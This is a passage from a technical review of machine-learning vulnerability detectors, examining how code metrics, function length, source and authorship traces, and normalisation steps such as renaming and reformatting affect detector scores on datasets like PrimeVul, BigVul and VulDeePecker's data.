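The filter $F$ selects parts of the tree, for example all `return` statements. The map $M$ gives each part a number, often 1, and $R$ combines the numbers into a sum, a maximum or an average. Renaming changes the text at the leaves of the tree but not the types of the nodes or their nesting, so $F$ selects the same parts as before. Of the 23 metrics that Weissberg and colleagues use, 21 don't depend on the text of names and literals. The exceptions are the number of unusual numeric constants and the number of memory allocations, which are identified by `alloc` in the name of the called function. A classifier that uses only the other 21 metrics is therefore invariant to renaming even without normalisation.

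Size in lines or in a language model's own tokens is less stable because both depend partly on the length of names. For example, a language model may split `input_buffer_length` into several tokens but `VAR2` into two. These changes obscure the size differences between functions but don't remove them. Truncation hides more of the differences. CodeBERT reads only the first 510 tokens of a function, so its input is the same length for a function of 600 tokens as for one of 6,000, but shorter for one of 80.

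### A flaw detector that reads 23 numbers

Weissberg and colleagues tested how well such counts detect vulnerabilities on PrimeVul. Twelve of their metrics measure complexity, such as the number of loops, branches, parameters and local variables. Five count warning signs such as `goto` statements, three count memory operations, and three describe the size and shape of the syntax tree. An automated search spent ten minutes trying fifteen kinds of conventional classifier on these numbers and combined the best into one detector. The researchers compared it with five language models that they fine-tuned on the functions' full text, and repeated every run ten times.

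| Detector | Parameters | F1 | PR-AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 code metrics | 7 million | 20.32% | 13.80% | 62.2% |
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.69% | 13.32% | 67.2% |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.50% | 13.38% | 69.2% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 6.7 billion | 18.57% | 13.22% | 63.2% |
| LineVul | 125 million | 18.48% | 11.68% | 68.4% |
| StarCoder 2 | 7.2 billion | 17.09% | 12.46% | 72.3% |
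| Random guessing | none | 4.42% | 2.33% | 50.2% |

UniXcoder's F1 is 0.37 points higher than that of the metrics-based classifier, which is well within the ±1.43-point uncertainty in UniXcoder's score. The metrics-based classifier reaches 98% of UniXcoder's F1 with 6% of its parameters. It beats two graph neural networks that use control flow and data flow, which reached an F1 of at most 17.8%, and two static analysers, which reached at most 14.2%.

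The metrics classifier's parity with the language models depends on the measure. It trails all five in balanced accuracy, which depends on where each detector sets its threshold, but comes out slightly ahead on PR-AUC, which does not. None of these detectors performs well. When Weissberg and colleagues allowed only a very small rate of false alarms, the metrics classifier missed 90.2% of the flawed functions and UniXcoder missed 92.8%.

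They then retrained the classifier on one metric at a time. Using only the number of local variables, it reached more than 90% of the F1 it had with all 23 metrics. Eight metrics each gave more than 75% on their own, including the number of nodes in the syntax tree and the number of nested control structures. Removing any one metric from the full set made no significant difference.

The language models in this study read ordinary code, with names and comments, so the experiment doesn't test normalisation directly. It does provide a baseline for such tests, because normalised PrimeVul functions still contain nearly everything the metrics classifier uses. A model trained on them could therefore reach an F1 of about 20% without learning what any function does.

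Ranking functions by length alone separates flawed from sound code almost as well as a fine-tuned CodeBERT does. Bian and colleagues ranked PrimeVul's test functions by their number of tokens and got an AUC of 81.3% and an F1 of about 20%, compared with 83.6% and 22.5% for CodeBERT. They then compared each flawed function only with sound functions whose length differed by no more than about 5%. Because this matching removes nearly all differences in length, the length ranking's AUC fell to 50.2%, about chance. CodeBERT's fell to 67.0%, so it had learned something besides length. However, a logistic regression on weighted word counts scored 64.7% on the same matched functions, so most of that extra skill doesn't require reading the code in order.

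### Changing the metrics with real commits

Two detectors can get the same score from different information. Weissberg and colleagues therefore ran four tests of whether the language models use what the metrics measure:

- They fitted a linear regression that predicts each metric from a model's internal representation of a function. For the number of tree nodes, it explained 91% of the variation for UniXcoder and 80% for CodeGen 2.5, so the information is available to the models.
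- They gave the 23 metrics to the language models as extra input. F1 changed by less than 0.14 points on average, less than the difference between two training runs of the same model.
- They correlated the models' predictions with the metrics across functions. The predictions of all five models correlated with them, most strongly where the regression had recovered a metric well.
- They changed the metrics and recorded how the predictions moved.

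The last test needs versions of the same function with different metrics. Artificial edits might produce code unlike anything in the training data, so the researchers took the previous and the next commit for each function from its project's history. For each commit they recorded how far the model's score moved and how far each of the 23 metrics moved. A linear regression turned the 23 differences into one predicted movement of the score. The coefficient of determination measures how well the predictions fit:

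$$R^2=1-\frac{E}{V},$$

where $E$ is the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual movement, and $V$ is the variance of the actual movements. A value of 1 would mean that the metrics account for every movement of the model's score, and a value of 0 that they predict no better than the average change. The result was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul. For CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, the two larger models, it was close to zero.

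Weissberg and colleagues call the relationship in the three smaller models causal, but that claim is too strong for their design because a real commit changes more than the metrics. Suppose a commit adds `if (len > 32) return -1;` to a function that lacked a check. This removes the flaw, but it also raises the numbers of branches, `return` statements and tree nodes. A model that responds to what the check does and a model that responds to the number of branches would both change their scores. The researchers acknowledge that a hidden variable of this kind would inflate their estimate. The estimate could also be too low, because a linear fit misses any non-linear use of the metrics.

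The near-zero values are harder to interpret. Weissberg and colleagues suggest that the larger models either analyse code in a more sophisticated way or rely on simple features outside the set of 23. They favour the second explanation because better analysis should have produced better scores. This is reasonable but not decisive, because StarCoder 2 has the lowest F1 of the five models but the highest balanced accuracy. A third possibility is that the larger models use names to recognise the project. Projects differ in how long and how nested their functions are, so predictions would then correlate with the metrics across functions. A single commit rarely changes a project's naming habits, so the predictions would hardly change from one version to the next. Normalisation would weaken that shortcut but not the dependence measured in UniXcoder.

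Bian and colleagues used a cleaner intervention, changing length without changing behaviour. They selected 133 pairs from PrimeVul in which the repaired function is longer than the flawed one, and padded the flawed function to the same length with comments from unrelated code. CodeBERT gave the padded copy a higher score than the unpadded original in about 98% of cases. A normaliser that deletes comments would undo this edit. But CodeBERT also scored the padded copy higher in about 95% of cases when the padding was declarations of unused variables, which survive renaming, reformatting and the deletion of comments. These declarations increase both the length and the number of local variables, so the test can't show which of the two raises the score. The other models were less consistent. Adding twice as many unused declarations had the opposite effect on GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, lowering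 the flawed function's ranking relative to the repaired one.

### Numbered placeholders and substitute cues

Two consequences for normalisation follow from these results. Both are inferences, not experimental findings.

Many pipelines number their placeholders, and the numbers reveal how many variables a function has. A function that contains `VAR17` has at least 17 variables. A model can therefore look for one token instead of finding the declarations and adding them up, as it would have had to do before normalisation. The metric that did so well on PrimeVul is different, because it counts declarations, treats `int i, j;` as one, and excludes parameters. In `save_name`, the highest placeholder is `VAR3` and the metric is 1. But the two are correlated, so renaming may make one of the strongest residual cues easier to learn.

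Using the same placeholder for every variable hides how many there are, but also which one the code checks. Numbering the placeholders at random breaks the guarantee that renamed versions of a function normalise to the same text. A tool could avoid both problems by first writing the function with unnumbered placeholders, then using that text as the seed for its random numbers. Every renamed version would then produce the same seed and the same final text, while the seventeenth variable could be `VAR402` in one function and `VAR31` in another. A model could still count the different placeholders, but no single token would reveal the total.

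The other consequence is that removing one cue has little effect while its substitutes remain. Long functions tend to have more variables, more branches and bigger syntax trees, which is presumably why Weissberg and colleagues could drop any metric without harm. In the invented example, the 40-line rule scored 75%. Suppose that 95% of the functions over 40 lines have more than eight variables, and only 5% of the shorter ones do. A rule that flags functions with more than eight variables then catches 770 of the 1,000 flawed functions and wrongly flags 320 of the 1,000 clean ones, for an accuracy of 72.5%. Hiding length lowers accuracy by only 2.5 points, even though the classifier had used nothing else. A small drop after removing one cue therefore doesn't show that the model ignored that cue.

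Researchers who study ordinary bugs met this overlap long ago. According to *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026), El Emam and colleagues found that most of the standard metrics for object-oriented classes lose their association with faults once one controls for the size of the class. The method is partial correlation. With $r_{mf}$ for the correlation between a metric and faults, and $r_{mz}$ and $r_{fz}$ for the correlations of each with size, it is

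$$r_{mf\cdot z}=\frac{r_{mf}-r_{mz}\,r_{fz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mz}^2)(1-r_{fz}^2)}}.$$

For example, if a metric correlates at 0.30 with faults and 0.90 with size, and size correlates at 0.33 with faults, the metric's partial correlation with faults, controlling for size, is about 0.01. Size therefore explains almost all of the metric's correlation with faults.

Controlling for length doesn't remove every regularity either. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, to pick out the flawed function in a pair of flawed and repaired versions. The repaired version is longer in 87.5% of their pairs, so always picking the shorter version is correct that often. On 564 pairs whose lengths differ by less than 5%, the median probe was still correct in 78% of cases, compared with 64% for a classifier based on weighted token counts.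 But on 125 pairs in which the repair had removed code, the median fell to 55%. The probes had mostly learned to recognise code that a repair adds. Added code is more closely related to the flaw than length is, but it reflects how people write repairs, and normalisation doesn't remove it.

Longer functions are more likely to be vulnerable across PrimeVul, but within these pairs the longer function is usually the non-vulnerable one. A model that has learned to label longer functions as vulnerable will therefore do well on the full test set but worse than chance on the pairs.

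### Counting words

The word-count classifier of Risse and colleagues is an ensemble of small decision trees. They trained and tested it in 30 minutes on a laptop, and also ran it on two datasets other than BigVul.

| F1 | Word counts | Best published system | Flagging every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

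The last column follows from the share of flawed functions in each dataset, and it affects how two of the rows should be interpreted. On Devign, the word-count classifier does slightly worse than a rule that flags every function, although its accuracy of 63% is well above the 52% from always answering "sound". On DiverseVul, it does barely better than that rule. Risse and colleagues suggest that DiverseVul may contain fewer exploitable features, but they don't regard the result as proof, since a different simple classifier might do better.

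The BigVul result stands out, but it is weak evidence about normalisation because the words include identifiers. The classifier can learn that a function mentioning a particular kernel structure is usually flawed. The 0.86 measures how well the classifier can exploit the raw data. Finding out how much it could still exploit after renaming would require running the same classifier on normalised functions.

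Its input would then resemble a list of code metrics. The counts of `return` and `goto` in a normalised function are two of the 23 metrics, and the sum of all the counts is the function's length. A high score on such input would show that a classifier can still solve a normalised dataset without knowing the order in which operations happen.

### Size as a real risk factor

There is a good case that size is part of the reason code is flawed, so a model that responds to size may be using a crude cause of flaws rather than a shortcut. *LEOPARD* (2019), which describes a method for choosing functions to inspect, argues that programmers find it harder to make correct decisions as the number of variables grows, and make more mistakes in checks that involve more of them. A programmer keeping track of 30 variables is more likely to forget a length check than one keeping track of three.

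Studies of Java code give this view some support. *The Repeat Offenders* (2025) compares methods without known bugs with extremely bug-prone ones and finds mostly large differences in every metric examined, including length, number of local variables and nesting depth. Methods with ordinary numbers of bugs differ from clean ones only by a small to medium amount. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) finds that longer methods had more bug fixes in every project, but the strength of this relationship varied greatly between projects, and size predicted bugs less well than it predicted how often programmers would change a method.

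That last finding matters for the security datasets, where the label "flawed" often means only that a security fix changed the function. If programmers change long functions more often for any reason, a commit that fixes one flaw and tidies the surrounding code will also change long functions more often. Part of the association between length and label may therefore come from the labelling rule. The size of the association also varies between datasets. Bian and colleagues divided functions into five groups by length and calculated the ratio of the share of flawed functions in the longest group to the share in the shortest. The ratio was 34 in PrimeVul, 13 in MegaVul, 7 in ReVeal and 6 in BigVul. PrimeVul incorporates BigVul, so the wide gap between them suggests differences in how the datasets were built more than in how programmers make mistakes.

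Even if size causes flaws, it can also be less useful for finding them than it sounds. If flaws were spread evenly over all code, long functions would contain more of them without being any worse written than short ones. Suppose a typical function has 45 tokens in PrimeVul's shortest group and 1,500 in its longest, which are plausible but invented figures. The measured shares of flawed functions in those groups, 0.27% and 9.38%, would then both amount to about six flawed functions per 100,000 tokens. A reviewer who chose the long functions would find more flaws per function but no more per hour of reading.

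Even so, if size is a real risk factor, it would make sense to use it to decide where to look first. Shin, Meneely and colleagues, in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, study metrics as a way for security experts to choose which code to inspect and test. *LEOPARD* sorts functions into bins by complexity and picks the most suspicious ones from each bin, so the longest functions don't fill the list. The model doesn't need to understand the code for these uses, but the metrics must also be related to vulnerability in the project under review. The evidence on this is discouraging, since the metrics-only classifier in *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* ranked QEMU's functions barely better than chance after training on FFmpeg.

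Language models without fine-tuning don't seem to treat length as a sign of danger in the same way. *SecVulEval* (2025) examines five language models' answers on 120 flawed functions. The median length of the functions a model caught was 14 to 33 lines, depending on the model, while the median for those it missed was 64 to 71 lines. A model that flagged functions for being long would show the opposite pattern. *SoK* (2025), a study of security across several uses of AI for code, reports that prompted models detect flaws better in longer functions and suggests that more context helps them. The two findings may be compatible because the studies use different measures. *SoK* uses F1, which rises with the share of flawed functions, and that share may be higher among long functions. *SecVulEval* counts only how many flawed functions the models catch.

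Even if function size is linked to risk, a high score is not evidence that a model recognises flaws. All 23 metrics have the same values for the flawed and the repaired `save_name`, so a classifier that reads only metrics must give both versions the same score. Lukas Pirch, a researcher on the metrics study, says in *Why AI-based vulnerability detection isn’t as advanced as we thought…* (2026), an article from his team's institute, BIFOLD, that such metrics can indicate a possible flaw but are "no direct proof" of one. The problem is worse when a repair changes a function's size. In 81% of PrimeVul's training pairs the repaired function is the longer one, so a detector that ranks longer functions as riskier would rank most functions higher after they were fixed.

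## Traces of author and source remain after normalisation

The counts that remain after normalisation can also reveal a function's source, which may be a project, an app store, a programmer or a language model. This matters when some sources have a higher proportion of flawed code than others. Devign's Linux functions, for example, are flawed more often than its Wireshark functions, so a classifier can improve its predictions by telling the two projects apart, without learning anything about flaws. Statisticians call the source a *confounder* here, because it affects both the text and the label and so makes them correlate.

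### From the source to the label

Suppose that, within each source, the text of a function $x$ contains no information about flaws. The best possible estimate is then

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid x)\,P(y=1\mid s),$$

where $s$ runs over the sources. The classifier works out where the function probably comes from and looks up how common flaws are there. Normalisation can only change the first factor, by making the source harder to recognise. The second depends on how researchers collected the data.

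Take two sources of equal size, with a share $q$ of flawed functions in one and $1-q$ in the other. If a classifier recognises the source with accuracy $a$, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the label, its accuracy in predicting the label is

$$aq+(1-a)(1-q)=\tfrac12+2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

With equally many functions from Linux and Wireshark, $q$ is 0.68, the share of Devign's Linux functions that are flawed. A classifier that identifies the project correctly 95% of the time predicts the label correctly for 66% of functions. If normalisation lowers its accuracy on the project to 80%, it still predicts the label correctly for 61%. The advantage disappears only when the classifier identifies the source no better than chance. When each class comes from its own source, $q$ is 1 and the classifier predicts the label exactly as well as it identifies the source.

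The Android malware data described earlier, in which the address play.google.com marked harmless apps, is an example of this last case. Arp and colleagues show how easily it arises with AndroZoo, the collection they used, which holds more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of its apps come from Google's store, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese markets. Anyone who samples harmless and malicious apps from AndroZoo without checking their origin will therefore build a dataset in which the store predicts the label.

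A normaliser that replaces strings would delete the address, but other marks of the store would probably remain. Arp and colleagues also tested Opseqs, a detector that reads sequences of instruction codes instead of web addresses. Its recall fell from 88% to 73% when the malicious apps also came from Google's store, a larger drop than for the detector that used the address. Malware that gets past Google's checks may be harder to recognise, so the whole drop can't be attributed to marks of the store.

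Authorship attribution, the task of identifying who wrote a piece of code, measures $a$ directly because the source is the label. In *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry*, a survey of 47 studies, Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis (2026) report that most of this research relies on a few datasets and assumes that the true author belongs to a known group. The assumption is unrealistic for a criminal investigation, but it fits a vulnerability dataset under a random split, where the projects in the test set also appear in the training set.

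### Human programmers

A classifier can recognise an author by pasted template code, which has little to do with style. Many studies use programs from Google Code Jam, a contest in which every participant solves the same problems. To save time, contestants paste a personal template of useful code into each file, whether or not the solution needs it. Arp and colleagues wrote a tool that deletes unused code and tested its effect on 1,632 C++ files, in which 204 authors had each solved the same eight problems. When they removed unused code from only the test files, the accuracy of two leading attribution methods fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level.

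Both methods had thus relied heavily on the templates, although they could identify authors almost as well from the rest of each file. Renaming and reformatting would have left even the templates in place, so the same unused functions would still appear in every file by a given author. Contest code exaggerates the problem, because programmers on ordinary projects don't paste a template of their own functions into each file.

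Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, asked whether any rewriting could hide a programmer's identity. They collected C solutions to eight contest problems by 30 authors, deleted the comments, expanded the macros and formatted the code with clang-format. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, still named the right author for 69% of the files and a neural network for 75%, compared with 3.3% for random guessing. The original papers on the two methods had reported about 98% on similar data. Horlboge and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of comments and original layout and to C allowing less variety than C++.

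They then tried stronger treatments, including a normaliser with 13 rules that standardise layout, names, data types and control structures. They also used two obfuscators, tools that make code hard for people to read. Stunnix scrambles names and encodes literals, while Tigress rebuilds much of the program.

| Treatment | Random forest, treated test files only | Random forest, retrained | Neural network, treated test files only | Neural network, retrained |
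|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normaliser | 20.4% | 53.3% | 14.6% | 52.9% |
| Stunnix | 37.1% | 62.5% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| Tigress | 3.3% | 24.6% | 3.3% | 12.1% |

The first row overstates how well the retrained methods work on normalised code, because Horlboge and colleagues trained and tested them on a mixture of original and normalised files. If the methods did as well on the original files as before, they attributed only about 38% and 30% of the normalised ones correctly. These rates are far above chance but far below the scores on formatted code. The obfuscator rows are easier to interpret because all training and test files had the same treatment. The random forest scored only six points lower on code obfuscated with Stunnix than on formatted code. It may still have relied partly on names, because Stunnix derived the new names by hashing the old ones.

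Horlboge and colleagues then found that strings, `#include` lines, the choice of library functions and the overall structure of a program revealed who wrote it. A detector that processes one function at a time never receives the `#include` lines, and most full pipelines replace strings. But these pipelines usually keep library calls and program structure, so a typical flaw detector still receives two of the four kinds of evidence.

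When the researchers extended Tigress to hide every clue they had found, accuracy dropped to 7.1% and 5.8%. They could use the attribution methods to check after each change what still identified the authors. Someone cleaning a vulnerability dataset can do the same with known classifiers, but doesn't know which cues the next model will use. Horlboge and colleagues prove that no method can hide authors from every possible classifier, using the same argument from program equivalence that rules out a perfect normaliser.

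### Machine-written code

These methods and contest programs predate the spread of language models that write code. Programs written by such models also carry traces of their source, even though the models learn from overlapping collections of public code. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) had eight models write 32,000 C programs and trained classifiers to name the model. BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned for the task, distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o with 94.8% accuracy, or 91.6% without comments. With five models from different companies, deleting the comments lowered its accuracy from 92.7% to 85.5%, where guessing would give 20%. Comments were a strong cue, but most of the accuracy came from other features of the code. The programs kept their names and layout, so this experiment covers only one step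 of normalisation.

In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 JavaScript programs from 20 models and ran them through Terser, a widely used minifier. They trained and tested their best classifier, a modified CodeT5, on the original programs and again on the minified ones.

| Task | Guessing | Original code | Shortened names |
|---|---|---|---|
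| Five GPT models | 20% | 95.8% | 90.0% |
| Ten models | 10% | 93.6% | 89.7% |
| Twenty models | 5% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

Minifying without renaming gave nearly the same results as the last column. The losses are small even though the classifier had no names, comments or layout to learn from.

These numbers could be too high if the classifiers recognised solutions to particular tasks instead of each model's style. Each model solved each of 250 tasks ten times, and Tihanyi and colleagues don't say whether they kept the training and test tasks separate. With a random split, a classifier could remember how GPT-4.1 had solved one task and recognise a variant of that solution in the test set. The C study has the same weakness, since its 4,000 tasks come from 300 templates. Tihanyi and colleagues also tested a classifier for five models on 500 programs for entirely new tasks, and it lost only one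 or two points. Memorised tasks are therefore unlikely to explain most of the accuracy, although this test used only unminified code.

Their results don't establish their conclusion that the classifiers rely on structure and data flow, because they trained no classifier on syntax trees or data flow alone. A simpler method, based only on how often each of 400 common tokens occurs in a program, identified the right model out of twenty 73.3% of the time after Terser had shortened the names, compared with 75.8% before. Minifiers normally leave the names of library functions and object properties unchanged, so each model's preference for certain functions could account for much of this accuracy.

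Whitespace is the easiest trace to remove. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) used 600,000 samples to train classifiers that distinguish human-written from machine-generated code. A random forest using simple measurements of each sample reached an F1 of 97.1%. The most useful measurements included the average numbers of leading spaces and leading tabs per line, the share of blank lines, and the estimated depth of the syntax tree.

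A formatter would erase the choice between tabs and spaces and some of the variation in blank lines, but indentation could still help a classifier. Once a tool indents every level by two spaces, the average number of leading spaces measures how deeply the code is nested rather than how its author typed it, and nesting may still differ between the two classes. Nirob and colleagues didn't reformat the code, so nobody knows how much of the 97.1% would remain.

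### What a trained classifier finds and a prompted model misses

Barkhordar and Thapa provide the clearest test of normalisation on current machine-written code. To check what their Python normaliser leaves behind, they trained a deliberately simple classifier, a logistic regression on weighted counts of two- to five-character sequences. They put all solutions to a given problem in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier could not benefit from memorising tasks, which complicates the JavaScript results.

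Before normalisation, the classifier identified which of five models had written a single solution 73.4% of the time. After normalisation, its accuracy fell to 40.7%, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. Normalisation removed over half of the classifier's advantage over chance.

In a second test, the classifier saw two solutions to the same problem and had to decide which model had written each one. The table compares the classifier with a rule that uses only the lengths of the two solutions.

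| Pair | Classifier, original | Classifier, normalised | Length rule, original | Length rule, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 94% | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 93% | 94% | 86% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 95% | 67% | 84% |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 96% | 53% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | 99% | 65% | 89% | 52% |

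Across the pairs of models tested, the classifier scored between 74% and 100% on original code. On normalised code, it scored 93% to 96% on pairs with GPT-5 and 58% to 83% on the others. Normalisation made Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 hard to tell apart because their solutions differed mainly in documentation. GPT-5 remained easy to identify, and its normalised solutions average 10.3 lines, compared with 6.1 to 8.4 for the other four models.

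One of GPT-5's solutions, which checks whether all tuples in a collection have the same length, shows where the extra lines come from. It takes the first tuple, catches the error that an empty collection causes, and compares the others in a loop. A terser programmer could write `return len(set(map(len, v0))) <= 1`. Both are reasonable solutions, and renaming doesn't make them more alike.

In the rows for Claude Haiku and Gemini, the length rule became more accurate after normalisation. All three models write long docstrings, which had masked the difference in the length of the code itself. Deleting the docstrings exposed this difference, which is harder to remove.

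The scores on normalised code exclude pairs that became identical, on which a classifier can only guess. This makes little difference for GPT-5, since 7% to 11% of its pairs became identical. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 the share is 28%, and scoring the identical pairs at 50% lowers the classifier's score from 65% to about 61%.

An error in data collection added another trace. Barkhordar and Thapa had asked each model to put its code between an opening and a closing marker, but Codestral ended 79 of its 257 answers with a second opening marker, which stayed in the code as an extra line. The line is valid Python, so the normaliser would keep it, and accuracy on Codestral and GPT-5.3-Codex fell only from 86% to 83% after normalisation. Someone would have to find such a line before thinking to write a normalisation rule for it.

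Language models that judged authorship from a prompt, without training, mostly performed near chance on normalised code. When GPT-5 had to pick its own solution over one by Grok 4 Fast, it was right 81.9% of the time on original code and 45.2% on normalised code. On the same normalised pairs, the length rule was right about 85% of the time and the trained classifier 94%. GPT-5 had apparently relied on docstrings, which all its own solutions had and few of Grok's did. Of the twelve judgments that Barkhordar and Thapa repeated on normalised code, ten had accuracies between 44% and 58%, none reliably different from chance.

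The other two stayed below the 50% expected by chance. Claude Haiku recognised its own code against GPT-5's only 35% of the time, because it tended to claim the longer solution and its own was longer in only 16% of the pairs. GPT-5.3-Codex had to identify the solution by Claude Opus 4.6 in pairs where the other was by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. On original code it was right in 8% of cases, and guessing would be unlikely to give so low a score. It could tell the two styles apart but attributed the documented solutions to Claude, although Opus had written hardly any docstrings. After normalisation it was right 39% of the time and still favoured the longer solution.

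A prompted model's drop to chance on normalised code is therefore poor evidence that the code no longer reveals its source. The model may only have lost the cue it was using, while a model trained on the data can find others. Most of these judges were small or fast models, and newer ones may do better. With around 200 pairs per test, the experiment could have missed effects of up to 14 points. The programs are short, and prompts to write code for automated tests may leave less room for style than a large project does. Still, a fine-tuned flaw detector is much more like the trained classifier than like the judges, because training rewards it for using any pattern that correlates with the label.

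### Coding style as evidence of flaws

Style may help in detecting vulnerabilities if careless habits lead to flaws. A programmer who forgets to check a return value in one function may well forget it in the next. *VulStyle* (Biringa, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea. Its detector has 125 million parameters and reads a function's text together with a list of "style features", which are mostly types of syntax-tree nodes, such as `if` statements, `return` statements, variable declarations and pointer types.

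Renaming, reformatting and deleting comments would leave nearly all of these features unchanged, and so would repairing `save_name`. The features overlap more with the code metrics in the previous section than with what most programmers would call style.

Biringa and colleagues compared VulStyle on five datasets with UniXcoder, which reads only the text. The last column of the table is derived from the share of flawed functions in each test set.

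| F1 | VulStyle | UniXcoder | Flagging every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 95.1% | 89.1% | 6.0% |
| VulDeePecker | 93.6% | 93.4% | 11.5% |
| Devign | 62.3% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| REVEAL | 45.3% | 42.8% | 18.7% |
| DiverseVul | 31.2% | 31.8% | 10.9% |

The VulStyle paper reports an F1 of 97.8% on VulDeePecker, but that figure is the detector's precision. The counts of right and wrong answers in the same row give an F1 of 93.6%, which is almost no better than UniXcoder's. On Devign, VulStyle scores slightly below a rule that flags everything, and its accuracy of 65.4% is about the same as UniXcoder's 65.2%. Its gain is large only on BigVul.

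BigVul is also where shortcuts work best. The word-count classifier of Risse and colleagues did far better there than on DiverseVul, and VulStyle also scores higher on BigVul. If the style features captured risky habits, they should help at least as much on DiverseVul, which covers more projects and has more reliable labels, but they don't help there at all. VulStyle flags 868 of the 1,913 flawed functions in DiverseVul's test set and wrongly flags 2,783 sound ones. More likely, the features help VulStyle recognise regularities in how BigVul's creators collected its functions. Help Net Security's article about the detector, *Can your coding style predict whether your code is vulnerable?*, makes a similar point, that high scores in this field often reflect how the dataset was built.

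This conclusion is an inference, because VulStyle also differs from UniXcoder in its pre-training, and harder flaws might explain part of the gap between the datasets. The ablation study doesn't settle the matter either. On BigVul, Biringa and colleagues report an F1 of 47% with the text alone, 59% with syntax-tree nodes added, 61% with style features added and 95% with both. The text-only version should score near CodeBERT, which gets 84% in the same study, so something other than the missing features probably held it back. The jump from 61% to 95% is also odd, since the style features are a selection from the same tree nodes. A better experiment would train on some projects and test on others, with and without the style features. The features should help on unseen projects only if they capture risky habits rather than marks of the source.

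Biringa and colleagues argue that VulStyle would be hard for an attacker to fool, because doing so would take coordinated changes to names, structure and style. They did not test this on reformatted, renamed or obfuscated code. The claim needs evidence, because LineVul also looked nearly perfect on BigVul but lost most of its advantage over chance when the code was only reformatted.

A trained classifier can tell which of twenty language models wrote a piece of code, even after minification. Help Net Security expects personal style to fade as these models write more of the code, since their output is uniform and free of individual habits. The attribution results suggest this is only partly right, because code from one model may look the same whichever developer asked for it but still differ from another model's code. A detector trained on such code would lose the programmer's habits, which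 might have helped predict risk, but could still pick up the model's style. If one model wrote most of the flawed examples in a dataset, its style would predict the label just as play.google.com did.

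## Evidence that normalisation deletes and artefacts that it adds

Normalisation can leave stylistic cues in the code and still remove the evidence of a flaw, as the full pipeline did when it replaced both `32` and `64` in `save_name`. Two later studies show how this affects a real system by examining what VulDeePecker, the early neural detector whose renaming scheme appears above, had learned.

### Slices cut to 50 tokens

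Li and colleagues built VulDeePecker's input around calls to library functions, rather than from whole functions, because many flaws come from misusing library functions. For a call such as `strcpy`, a commercial analysis tool traces the data flow backwards and collects the statements that affect the call's arguments. For a call that brings in outside data, such as `recv`, it collects the statements that the data affects. The collected statements form one snippet, which can span several functions. The network takes exactly 50 tokens, so the system pads shorter snippets with zeros and cuts longer ones at the end farther from the library call.

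The 2018 paper describes no step for numbers or strings, but both later studies also replace numbers with `INT0`, `INT1` and so on, and strings with `STR0`. Their findings about lost numbers apply to this fuller preprocessing.

Arp and colleagues used the buffer-related part of the data, which holds 39,757 snippets, 26% of them flawed. While reading a random sample by hand, they noticed that some buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class, so they counted the sizes of `char` arrays in the whole dataset.

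| Array size | Number of arrays | Share in snippets without a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 75.7% |
| 32 | 116 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 6,364 | 67.8% |
| 128 | 26 | 92.3% |
| 1,024 | 100 | 96.0% |

A network given these numbers could learn to treat an array of 32 or 1,024 characters as safe, whatever the program copies into it. This shortcut would be small. The three sizes with the most uneven labels account for only 242 arrays, and the label split for the most common size, 100, is close to the 74% expected if size and label were unrelated.

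### What the network relied on

Arp and colleagues used *layer-wise relevance propagation* to see which tokens drove the network's predictions. The method works backwards through the network from a prediction and divides the credit for it among the input tokens. `INT1` was among the ten tokens with the most credit in 70.8% of the training snippets, an opening bracket in 61.1%, an asterisk in 47.2% and `INT2` in 45.7%. Brackets and asterisks are common in C code of both classes, so by themselves they do little to distinguish the classes. Arp and colleagues note that the number placeholders often stand for buffer sizes, and conclude that the network combines artefacts of the dataset.

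However, the network can't have learned that 32 is a safe size, because it never receives the number 32. It can only learn where numbers appear and how many different ones there are. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) prints two snippets from the same detector's input, and in both the numbering restarts on every line. With that numbering, `INT1` appears only on lines with at least two different numbers, such as `source[100-1]`. Subtracting 1 to leave room for the end of a string is common in C, but automatically generated test cases repeat it in the same form thousands of times. The credit given to `INT1` may therefore reflect the templates behind the synthetic snippets, but this is a guess that neither study tested.

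Rankings of this kind also depend on the explanation method. Warnecke and colleagues compared six methods on the detector, and each produced a different top ten. For one buffer overflow, one method highlighted the call that fills the source array, while another highlighted the `memmove` that causes the overflow and counted the first call as evidence against a flaw. To judge the methods, the researchers deleted the tokens each ranked highest and measured how fast the network's score fell. Relevance propagation came third of the six on this detector, so its list of tokens is usable but not exact. Much of the credit again went to semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which the researchers read as a sign of overfitting.

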